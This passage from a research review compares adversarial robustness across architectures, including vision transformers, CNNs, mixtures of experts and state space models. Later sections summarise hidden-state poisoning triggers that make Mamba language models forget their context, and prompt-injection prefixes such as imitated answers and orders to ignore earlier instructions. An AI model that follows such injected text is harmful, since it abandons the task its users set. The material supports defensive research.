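Half of the sentences in the grammar task were ungrammatical from the start, so 50.7% means that the models correctly rejected nearly every scrambled sentence. The same architecture with the same pre-training can therefore be very sensitive to word order or nearly indifferent to it. It is hard to tell whether the task or the training data explains the difference, because the grammar task is also the only one whose training examples include many badly formed sentences. Models trained on it still make mistakes. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues rearranged runs of three words, BERT accepted 19% of the resulting sentences as grammatical.

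In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined versions of RoBERTa that an earlier study had pre-trained on scrambled text. When fine-tuned on GLUE tasks, these models scored on average only 3.3 points lower than normal RoBERTa. They scored 8.1 points lower on a group of harder tasks, such as working out whom "he" refers to when Sid explains a theory to Mark. Models seem insensitive to word order partly because they are tested on tasks that seldom require it.

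The same study also identifies an architectural cause of insensitivity to word order. RoBERTa learns position embeddings, which are vectors that mark where each token stands in the input. A version without them could not represent word order at all, and lost 18.6 points on GLUE and 19.8 on the harder tasks. But ordinary BERT and RoBERTa have position embeddings, so this cannot explain why they ignore word order.

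For images, Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training objective. Training with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, does little to make a model learn more about an image once one cue predicts the label. They added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the class. A ResNet and their reversible network both learned the training set perfectly. When they removed the pixel from the test images, the ResNet misclassified 73.8% of them and the reversible network 57.1%, because the networks' predictions had come to depend on almost nothing in the digit itself. When they trained the reversible network with a new objective that discouraged it from leaving information about the label unused, its error fell to 34.7%. This 22-point reduction is larger than the 17-point difference between the two architectures.

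Task and training explain over-invariance better than architecture does. Models of every type tested use whichever cues are enough to predict the label, often a few words or textures. Architecture seems to affect how strong the over-invariance is and which changes reveal it, as in the gap between ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network on shuffled patches. However, none of the comparisons between architectures matched pre-training, size and training recipe.

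## Attacks aimed at the mechanism of one architecture

The experiments described so far tried to apply the same kinds of change to every model. Researchers have also designed attacks on the mechanism that sets one architecture apart, such as self-attention's weighting of tokens or a state space model's fixed-size memory. A successful attack of this kind shows that the mechanism can fail. Showing that robustness depends on architecture also requires evidence that models without the mechanism withstand a comparable attack, and that evidence is usually weaker.

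### Patches that capture attention

Self-attention turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a transformer splits an image into 196 patches, and one patch's score is s higher than the others, which are all equal. That patch gets a weight of eˢ/(eˢ + 195), which is 0.5% for s = 0, 43% for s = 5 and 99% for s = 10. An attacker who controls one patch could therefore raise its score until the other patches have almost no weight. A convolution has no equivalent mechanism because its filters are fixed and local.

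*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack based on this idea. The attack picks the patch that draws the most attention in an early layer, then changes its pixels by any amount to raise both the classification error and the attention the patch receives. For convolutional networks, it picks the patch whose pixels have the largest gradients and changes them only to raise the error.

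Under a conventional attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, DeiT-S's accuracy was almost 19 points higher than ResNet-50's. But when the attack targeted a single patch, DeiT-S's accuracy was 6.3%, compared with 24.0% for ResNet-50. With four attacked patches, both models' accuracy was close to zero, so the convolutional network is also vulnerable to patch attacks to some degree.

It is less clear that capturing attention caused the difference. The 6.3% comes from a version of the attack that used attention only to choose the patch. When Fu and colleagues chose the patch at random, DeiT-S's accuracy was still only 7.4%, against 31.6% for ResNet-50. On the larger DeiT-B, explicitly pulling attention towards the patch lowered accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Most of the damage came from allowing a very large change in one small area, although such a change may well capture attention even when the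 attack isn't designed to do so.

The most informative experiment fixed the number of pixels the attacker could change and varied where those pixels could be. A patch has 256 pixels, and the whole image has about 50,000.

| Pixels changed | Location | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 25 | Anywhere | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| 201 | One patch | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| 201 | Four patches | 7.6% | 9.5% |
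| 201 | Anywhere | 6.8% | 0.4% |

With 201 changed pixels, DeiT-S trailed by ten points when they were all in one patch and led by six when they could be anywhere. The interaction is clear, since 2,500 test images give each figure a standard error of at most one point. The strength of the change also matters. When the attacker could change each pixel in one patch by up to 8/255, DeiT-S led 66.8% to 51.2%, but at 128/255 it trailed 14.5% to 24.6%. The point where the order flips also depends on model size, because DeiT-B still led ResNet-152 with 201 changed pixels in one patch.

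Fu and colleagues used published weights, so the training recipes differed. This probably favoured the transformer, because DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, the augmentation that closed the texture-patch gap in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explained in *Give Me Your Attention* why ordinary attacks tend to miss this weakness. A perturbation can affect an attention layer's output through the values or through the attention weights. When softmax is nearly saturated, a small change to the scores barely changes the weights. In the vision transformers they measured, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Projected gradient descent therefore treats the weights as almost fixed, even though a larger change to the scores could redirect attention completely. Patch-Fool has the same problem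 because it measures attention after softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues instead raised the scores before softmax.

They also identified conditions that make capture easier. In a trained transformer, the queries tend to lie close together, and so do the keys, but the two groups are far apart. Moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for nearly all of them. Large weights amplify the movement. In the first layer of a trained ViT-B, the matrix that converts pairs of tokens into scores could stretch a change by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. The vulnerability therefore comes from what the network learns as well as from the attention formula.

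The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images when an attack changed one patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. The ordinary attack is projected gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The last column gives the lower accuracy from two versions of the attention attack.

| | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
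| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 39.8% |

Much of the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformers already appears under the ordinary attack. The patch's position may exaggerate the gap, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a central patch could do more harm to a convolutional network. Training also matters a great deal. ViT-B and DeiT-B share the same design, but on the larger images one kept 1.9% and the other 39.8%. Both models use self-attention, so it can't explain this 38-point difference.

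The attention term made the biggest difference on DETR, a hybrid that finds objects by passing the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch in a corner of the image, covering less than 0.64% of it, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. On the version with a 101-layer convolutional network, an ordinary attack reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 31.8, and adding the attention term reduced it to 2.1. An attack that only redirected attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the model's output, did equally well. This is the best evidence that captured attention can cause a failure by itself. The experiment used only 100 images. It also included no purely convolutional detector, so it doesn't show how much a distant patch would lower such a detector's score.

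Some transformers are more vulnerable to Patch-Fool than others. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, ran the attack on randomly chosen patches. Attacking one patch reduced accuracy to 6.6% for DeiT-S and 40.3% for Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. Swin's small attention windows probably limit how many tokens an attacked patch can affect at once. If so, the weakness comes from attention over the whole image rather than from transformers in general.

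### Phase and frequency

An image can also be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves give broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves give edges and fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Changing the phases moves the peaks relative to one another, so edges blur or appear in the wrong places even if every amplitude stays the same.

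Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked images both through their pixels and through their Fourier components, the waves of different frequencies that add up to an image. They found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on phase (the positions of the waves) and on low frequencies, which can make them more vulnerable to attacks on selected frequencies. The difference is one of degree, because phase carries much of the information about shape, and any model that recognises objects by shape needs it.

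Convolutional networks have their own vulnerable frequency range. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered perturbations to keep only low or only high frequencies, then raised the limit on their size from 0.001 to 0.01.

| | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | 75.0% to 59.0% | 47.0% to 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% to 55.8% | 66.3% to 33.4% |

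Both models lost about 16 points to low-frequency perturbations, but the convolutional network lost far more than the transformer to high-frequency ones. An attack that spreads fine noise over the whole image will therefore tend to make the transformer look more robust.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, the low and middle frequencies of adversarial examples did most of the damage to three vision transformers and affected convolutional networks less. This doesn't quite fit the earlier figures, in which ViT-B/16 lost more to high frequencies than to low ones. However, the 2025 experiments filtered the complete altered image, while the 2021 experiments filtered only the perturbation. Both studies found that convolutional networks depend more heavily on high frequencies than transformers do, and that which model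 looks more robust can change with the frequency range the attacker uses.

### Mixture-of-experts image models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that weights their outputs for each input. The model's output is F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and aᵢ(x) is its weight. An attacker could cause the router to send an image to an unsuitable expert or cause the experts themselves to produce wrong outputs.

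In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the experts with attacks on the router. They used models with four experts, with ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and small vision transformers for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. To target the experts, they searched for a perturbation while holding the router's weights fixed. To target the router, they held the experts' outputs fixed. They then measured the complete model's accuracy on the perturbed images.

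| | Whole model attacked | Experts attacked | Router attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient descent | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 14.3% | 3.0% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet, gradient descent | 34.5% | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 14.2% | 26.1% | 59.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are more vulnerable than the router, and suggest that this is because the router is a single layer and the experts are more complex. Another possible reason is that sending an image to the wrong expert does little harm if that expert can also recognise it.

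The CIFAR-10 rows also show that the standard gradient attack on the whole model greatly overestimated its robustness. All the perturbations obeyed the same size limit and were tested on the complete model, so a thorough attack on the whole model should do at least as much damage as an attack on the experts. The standard attack left 52.5% accuracy, when the true figure was at most 3.1%, apparently because the router misdirected the search. Someone who ran only that attack would have concluded that this mixture was quite robust without any adversarial training.

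Adversarial training changes which part is weaker. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the model kept 73.9% accuracy when only the experts were attacked, 78.9% when only the router was, and 53.7% when both were attacked together. Training was also unstable. Accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly because perturbed images made the router switch to a less robust expert, a failure that can occur only in a model with a router. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the expert that the router ranked second. Accuracy under attack on the whole model then rose to 69.1%, and the router became slightly weaker than the experts. These figures may be too high because they come from a gradient descent attack, which had missed much of the weakness in the mixture without adversarial training.

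Judging whether routing itself makes a model more or less robust requires an ordinary network for comparison. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced blocks of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with groups of experts and trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The experts improved robustness only slightly with ordinary training, but a single layer of them near the end of the network gave a consistent improvement over the plain ResNet when adversarial training was used.

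The cause may be the extra parameters, since every expert adds weights even when the network uses only one or two per image. Routing sometimes reduced robustness too. With one method of balancing the experts' workload, the router sent most images to a few experts, which received most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts were more robust alone than the complete model with its router. Pavlitska and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of smaller experts, made of individual filters, in which mixtures and ordinary networks behaved alike under adversarial training. The evidence so far doesn't show that mixtures of experts are generally more or less robust than ordinary networks.

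### Visual state space models

VMamba, a state space model for images, scans image patches horizontally and vertically, in both directions. Each scan passes information along in a hidden state, so a gap or disturbance could affect everything scanned after it. Two studies from 2024 tested this but disagree on how serious the problem is.

Du and colleagues found that VMamba withstood whole-image attacks better than transformers. They mainly compared it with Swin, which has a similar staged layout, using a five-step attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 on models without adversarial training. They then repeated the attack while ignoring the gradient through one of VMamba's parameters at a time. One of these, Δ, is computed from each patch and controls how much VMamba's state changes when it processes that patch.

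| Model size | Swin | VMamba | VMamba, ignoring Δ's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Small | 18.3% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Base | 21.6% | 33.8% | 23.2% |

Du and colleagues interpret the fall in the two larger models as evidence that Δ helps defend them. A better interpretation is that Δ's gradient misdirects the attack, which an attacker can avoid by leaving that gradient out. Without it, the base model leads Swin by 1.6 points rather than 12.2. The smaller models keep a clearer lead, at least against this weak attack.

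They also report that ignoring the gradient of A, the parameter that governs how the state decays, made no difference, and infer that attacks can't estimate it. But unlike B, C and Δ, A is a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the image, so no gradient reaches the pixels through it. Ignoring its gradient would make no difference even for a completely vulnerable model.

The first study had no convolutional baseline, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) included ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Against a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the base versions of VMamba, ConvNeXt and Swin kept 51.2%, 51.3% and 54.8% accuracy, respectively. A 20-step attack reduced nearly every model's accuracy almost to zero. Neither result suggests that a state space model is inherently more robust than a modern convolutional network.

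Malik and colleagues tested the scanning path by removing more and more pixels from each patch along the direction of a scan. VMamba performed well, even though this should most affect a model that depends on an unbroken path. ConvNeXt, which has no scan, also performed well, while ViT did poorly. Scanning in four directions may protect VMamba, because patches that come last in one scan come first in the opposite one.

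Du and colleagues found that Swin coped far better than VMamba when whole patches were removed at random, and they blamed breaks in VMamba's scanning path. Malik and colleagues also found Swin ahead. With 90% of the patches removed, Swin-T kept 47.2% accuracy, VMamba-T 34.8% and ConvNeXt-T 16.7%. The scanning explanation is doubtful, however, because ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with no scan and it did worse than VMamba-T. When Du and colleagues removed the same amount of the image as scattered pixels instead of patches, VMamba did better than Swin.

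Du and colleagues describe VMamba as more sensitive than Swin to shuffled image patches, while Malik and colleagues describe it as generally less sensitive. Malik and colleagues' results are mixed. With the image in 16 pieces, VMamba-T led Swin-T by one point, but with 256 pieces it trailed by 15.5% to 25.8%. The base version of VMamba led at both settings. Some of the disagreement may come from the weights, since Malik and colleagues used a later version of VMamba.

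Du and colleagues also moved an attacked patch through all 196 positions in the image and found VMamba most vulnerable near the centre. They suggest this is because its scans finish there, but scans that run from one edge to the other finish at an edge. A simpler explanation is that the object is usually in the centre.

The ranking of architectures also varies after adversarial training. Malik and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned pre-trained models and found that the tiny state space model did best on larger photographs, with ViT last. On CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, which they note contain many fewer patches, ViT did better than the state space models. An advantage that depends on sequence length would be consistent with the difference in mechanism, though the models' pre-training could also have contributed.

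### How a state space model can lose its memory

A language model normally reads text in one direction, so it can't compensate for a disturbed hidden state by scanning the other way. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) argue that a short piece of text, which they call a trigger, can make a Mamba-based model forget the text that came before it.

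Their argument starts from the update hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ. The first term is what remains of the old state, and the second is what the current token adds. After L more tokens, repeated substitution gives

hₜ₊ₗ = (Aₜ₊ₗ · … · Aₜ₊₁)·hₜ + contributions from the L new tokens

If each of these matrices shrinks every vector to at most a fraction ρ of its length, with ρ below 1, then what remains of the old state has length at most ρᴸ·‖hₜ‖. Let m be the largest contribution that any one of the allowed tokens can make. The old state becomes smaller than m once

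L > ln(‖hₜ‖/m) / (−ln ρ)

In Mamba, Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is negative and Δₜ is a positive number computed from the current token. With A = −1, a token with Δₜ = 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state, and six such tokens keep 94%. If Δₜ = 1, each token keeps 37%, and six keep only 0.25%. If the old state were initially 100 times as large as m, five tokens with Δₜ = 1 would make it smaller than m.

In normal text, the same operation lets the model discard material it no longer needs. The attack exploits the incoming token's influence on how much the model discards. A transformer can still access each earlier token within its context limit, even if its attention shifts elsewhere, as it did with the image patches.

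The proof does not fully establish that a trigger irreversibly overwrites the state. Making a vector smaller doesn't remove the information in it, although rounding and newer content can obscure it. The new tokens' contributions could also partly cancel one another. The proof covers only one layer and assumes the vocabulary contains tokens that strongly shrink the state.

To check the first layer, Le Mercier and colleagues built six-token triggers by trying random candidates one at a time. In the best case, the layer's state after a passage and the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with its state after the trigger alone, so the passage had left hardly any trace.

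### Mamba and Pythia

The main experiment tested whether forgetting in this sense changes a model's answers. Le Mercier and colleagues gave each model the abstract of a recent paper, then one of seven hand-written triggers, then six unrelated abstracts, and asked true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They reported a skill score, which is 0 for accuracy at or below 50% and 1 for perfect accuracy.

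Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, are the same size and were trained on the same text, without fine-tuning. The triggers lowered Mamba's skill score by 62% on average, while Le Mercier and colleagues report a 41% rise for Pythia. Scores hardly changed for SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size fine-tuned to follow instructions, or for Jamba-1.7-Mini, a much larger hybrid in which seven-eighths of the layers are Mamba.

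| | Score without trigger | Average score with trigger | Approximate change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 62.1% to 54.5% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 | 51.7% to 52.6% |
| SmolLM3 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100% to 99.9% |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100% to 99.9% |

The contrast between 62% and 41% makes the experiment look more decisive than it is. Pythia's individual results give a rise of about 59%, but either percentage amounts to roughly one extra correct answer in a hundred. Because of a floor effect, Pythia's score had almost no room to fall: it was barely above chance before the attack.

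Mamba's loss of accuracy is well supported. Without a trigger, it answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly across four versions of the prompt, far more than guessing would explain. Five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points, and each of these losses was statistically significant. The other two lowered it by less than two points. In a separate test, accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the trigger was a statement that the earlier text had been deleted, and by 5.4 points when it was a nearly identical statement that the text had been kept. The loss therefore doesn't seem to come from Mamba following an instruction to forget.

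Le Mercier and colleagues included SmolLM3 to answer the objection about Pythia, and it shows that a transformer can be unaffected even when its accuracy has plenty of room to fall. But SmolLM3 differs from Mamba in fine-tuning and ability as well as architecture. A model that can answer the questions easily may still answer correctly despite some interference. Jamba's results make this more plausible, since it was also instruction-tuned and unaffected despite being mostly Mamba, but its attention layers could equally explain its results.

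The comparison lacks a fine-tuned Mamba as capable as SmolLM3. Le Mercier and colleagues say that no open model of that kind and size existed, and that their architectural claim therefore rests on the mechanism rather than on the comparison.

### Searching for stronger triggers

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed too. An automated search found triggers that overwrote the first layer's state even more thoroughly than the hand-written ones did. Most of them harmed Mamba's answers less, however, so overwriting that state is evidently not enough to cause the failure.

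Le Mercier and colleagues propose that a second stage follows in the middle layers. They report a correlation of −0.97 between the size of layer 29's output after a trigger and the score on the questions. This figure seems to depend on a scoring error they describe elsewhere in the paper. For one trigger, an early version of the scoring program cut the first letter off every answer and marked them all wrong. Using the published numbers for the prompt that reminds the model which abstract matters, the correlation is almost exactly −0.97 if that trigger is scored zero, but about −0.1 with its corrected score. A trigger optimised to enlarge layer 29's output outperformed six of the seven hand-written ones, so the layer may still matter, but the evidence is much weaker than a correlation of −0.97 would be.

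The only trigger that made Jamba fail the retrieval test contained a special end-of-text marker. It reduced Jamba, Mamba and Pythia to a score of zero, but three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this failure isn't specific to state space models. Some of it may also be due to the scoring error, because they list the same marker, used alone on Mamba, among the results that error produced.

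The derivation also covers Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, in which all the state values in a group shrink by the same factor. The seven original triggers had inconsistent effects on Mamba-2 and sometimes raised its score, which was already low. A language model then proposed 95 new triggers, and 37 of them pushed Mamba-2 below 50% accuracy. In Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, six of the original triggers did no harm and the seventh lowered the score from 0.892 to 0.683. Text that works on a pure state space model can therefore affect a hybrid, but not reliably.

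### Prompt injection in Jamba and Llama

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is meant to process. For example, a document to be summarised might contain an order to do a different task. Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether text resembling their triggers makes prompt injection easier. They compared Jamba with two Llama transformers on three kinds of task, adding prefixes before the hidden instruction. One prefix imitated a finished answer, another was an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a third combined both with a break in the text. Higher figures mean the attack worked better.

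| | No prefix | Imitated answer | Combined prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The combined prefix increased the attack's success by about half on Jamba and about a quarter on the smaller Llama, but reduced it by 39% on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues present these results as clean evidence of a weakness specific to state space models.

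The middle column doesn't support that conclusion. In the paper's tests on Mamba, text imitating a finished answer accounted for most of the forgetting. The same kind of text raised the attack's success by 46% on both Jamba and the larger Llama. The larger Llama resisted the combined prefix only because telling it to ignore earlier instructions made it less likely to follow the hidden one, according to a footnote. Jamba had the largest absolute increase, at 22 points against 13, and the highest success rates throughout. But the larger Llama, a pure transformer with no hidden state to overwrite, showed the same relative increase, so something other than hidden-state poisoning can produce it. The three models also differed in their training, including their training to resist manipulation.

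*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion language models also show safety failures linked to how they generate text. These models fill in masked words over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right.

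## Whether an attack made on one model works on another

Transfer experiments are a more direct test of whether models share a weakness than attacks aimed at one mechanism, which can't show this for models without that mechanism. A researcher uses one model, the surrogate, to make adversarial examples, then gives the same examples to another model, the target. The attack never uses the target's weights or gradients, so if the target fails too, the two models probably share some weakness.

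Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, take m images that both models classify correctly, attack each one on surrogate i, and count how many of the altered images target j gets wrong:

transfer rate from i to j = (number of altered images that j misclassifies) / m

If they included images that the target already misclassified, its ordinary mistakes would count as transfer.

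A low transfer rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Many different perturbations may fool the surrogate, and the attack finds whichever one the surrogate's gradients lead to, whether or not it would work on other models. The attack can therefore overfit to the surrogate, much as a classifier can overfit to its training data. Some attacks also stop too early. TextFooler stops rewording a passage as soon as the surrogate's answer changes, so many of its examples barely fool even the surrogate. This may be part of why BERT correctly classified most of the film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network.

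Mahmood and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with first observing that attacks transfer between models. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues described how attackers could use transfer against a model whose internals they can't see. The attacker can label images with the target's outputs, train a surrogate model on them, and attack the surrogate to produce images that may also fool the target. Most of the early work on images used convolutional networks as both surrogate and target.

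### Transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between every pair of seven ImageNet models, using 1,000 images per pair and an ℓ∞ limit of about 16/255. They tried three attacks on each pair and kept the highest transfer rate. The table shows five of the models. BiT-50 is a ResNet-type convolutional network pre-trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

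| Surrogate | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Nearly 90% of attacks transferred between the two ViTs and between the two ordinary ResNets, compared with 19% to 44% between a ViT and an ordinary ResNet.

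Architecture can't be the only reason, because BiT-50 is convolutional like ResNet-50, yet attacks made on it fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, less often than attacks made on either ViT did. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on ViT-L fooled BiT-50 42.5% of the time, while those made on an ordinary ResNet fooled it 22.5% of the time. ViT-L and BiT-50 had both gone through large-scale pre-training, but the ordinary ResNet had not. Image size matters too. The transfer rate between a version of ViT-L for 224-by-224-pixel images and one for 512-by-512-pixel images was 64.5% in one direction and 43.4% in the other.

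The rates also depend on which model the attack was made on. Attacks made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 almost twice as often as attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports the same asymmetry and attributes it to the fine, high-frequency patterns that attacks on convolutional networks rely on. These patterns tend to be specific to one model, and transformers use them less.

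Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, studied the asymmetry in six pre-trained models. They trained only a new final layer for each model, on one of three collections of small photographs. They then scored each model on how well its attacks fooled the others and on how easily the others' attacks fooled it. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.88 and 0.30 for ViT, against averages of 0.59 and 0.96 for two ResNets. DeiT, Swin and ConViT fell in between, at 0.71 and 0.60.

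Li and colleagues describe those three as hybrids of convolution and attention and conclude that the transformer architecture is best for both attack and defence. They base that conclusion on a single ViT. Most researchers class DeiT and Swin as transformers, and DeiT's only connection to convolution is that a convolutional network taught it during training. The contrast also depends on perturbation size. Li and colleagues chose a limit of 4/255 because many models reached a transfer rate of 100% at 8/255.

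A high transfer rate from one model to another may mean only that the target is easy to fool. A fragile target will fail on many perturbations, including some that have little to do with the surrogate's weakness. Transfer rates can therefore differ between the two directions, which would not happen if they depended only on what the models have in common.

### How much depends on the attack

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, show how much the choice of attack can change the transfer rate. They used four vision transformers as surrogates, and eight vision transformers and four convolutional networks as targets. All attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives average success rates on targets other than the surrogate.

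| Attack | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Ten steps | 26.2% | 14.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 49.1% | 35.6% |
| Wei and colleagues' attack | 58.7% | 42.6% |

An attack that takes ten small steps usually does more damage to the surrogate, the model it is made on, than one that takes a single large step. The ten-step attack also helped against other transformers but was less effective against convolutional networks, as one would expect if it had overfitted to the surrogate. Adding momentum more than doubled the success rate on convolutional networks without using any knowledge of their architecture. Testing only the ten-step attack without momentum would have made it seem that transformers and convolutional networks share very few weaknesses.

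Wei and colleagues made three changes to the ten-step attack. They treated the surrogate's attention weights as constants when computing gradients, altered a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and rewarded larger perturbations. With ViT-B as the only surrogate, the first change alone raised the attack's success rate on convolutional networks from 10.6% to 18.8%, and all three together raised it to 36.2%.

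Attacks transfer better when they ignore attention gradients, which suggests that the weaknesses the model families share lie mainly in the features they extract. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack instead targeted attention scores directly and was very effective on some transformers. A model can have both kinds of weakness, but a transfer experiment will mostly detect the kind it shares with other models.

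Even the strongest of these attacks had a success rate 16 percentage points lower on convolutional networks than on transformers, so better attacks reduce the effect of architecture but don't eliminate it.

An attack that uses both models' gradients fools both much more often than an attack made on one model transfers to the other. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that sends each image at random to either a large ViT or a large BiT network. On ImageNet, attacks made on the ViT alone fooled the BiT network only 26.3% of the time, but a joint attack that followed a weighted sum of both models' gradients succeeded against the defence 91.8% of the time. Since that figure is an average over the two models, at least 84% of the images must have had a single perturbation that fooled both. On CIFAR-10, the joint attack succeeded 74.0% of the time, so at least 48% of the images must have had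 one.

Perturbations that fool both families are therefore common, even though an attack on one family often doesn't produce them. The families may still fail for different reasons, because an image has so many pixels that one perturbation may be able to combine two unrelated patterns, each of which fools one model.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, tests whether attacks made on a model transfer better to other models when the first model is adversarially trained. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures but tested transfer on a smaller set. They made attacks on four small models, three convolutional and one ViT, and tried them on eight larger ones, seven convolutional and one ViT. Each model had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack used momentum, averaged its gradients over copies of the image at different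 brightness levels, and had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

The table gives the targets' accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, averaged from the paper's individual results. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer. "Robust" means adversarially trained. The type of surrogate comes first in each heading.

| Surrogate to target | Ordinary to ordinary | Robust to ordinary | Ordinary to robust | Robust to robust |
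|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to ViT | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| ViT to convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 26.6% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more than attacks made on ordinary ones in seven of the eight comparisons, both within and across families. The difference was largest when the target was also adversarially trained. Over all pairs, these targets' accuracy was 48.1% against attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.2% against attacks from adversarially trained ones, compared with about 64% on unaltered images.

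The exception was transfer from the small ViT to an ordinarily trained larger one, where attacks made on the ordinary version of the small ViT did more damage than attacks made on its adversarially trained version. The same was true of two pairs of closely related convolutional networks, from the DenseNet and EfficientNet families. A perturbation that is too specialised to fool models in general may still work on a close relative of the model it was made on.

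Architecture still mattered after adversarial training. The adversarially trained convolutional surrogates reduced convolutional targets to 9.0% but the ViT only to 19.3%, and the ViT surrogate did more damage to the other ViT than to convolutional targets. However, each ViT-to-ViT figure comes from only one pair of models. The study included no state space model and lists Mamba-based vision models as future work.

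The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models rely on similar, recognisable parts of objects. In its ostrich example, the pixels that most influence the adversarially trained network lie on the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network depends more on feather texture and background. A perturbation aimed at the head and legs should affect any model that uses them. The paper supports this explanation with example images rather than a measurement across all the models, but the explanation fits other evidence that robust models become similar.

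The perturbations were also eight times the 2/255 limit used in adversarial training. Even at 5/255, a direct attack had reduced the adversarially trained ViT target to 7.8% accuracy. The results therefore show that these models share weaknesses to perturbations larger than those they were trained to resist, but not that attacks would transfer as well within the training limit. The paper's warning that adversarial training could make other people's models less secure is therefore premature for small perturbations.

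### Attacks on vision-language models

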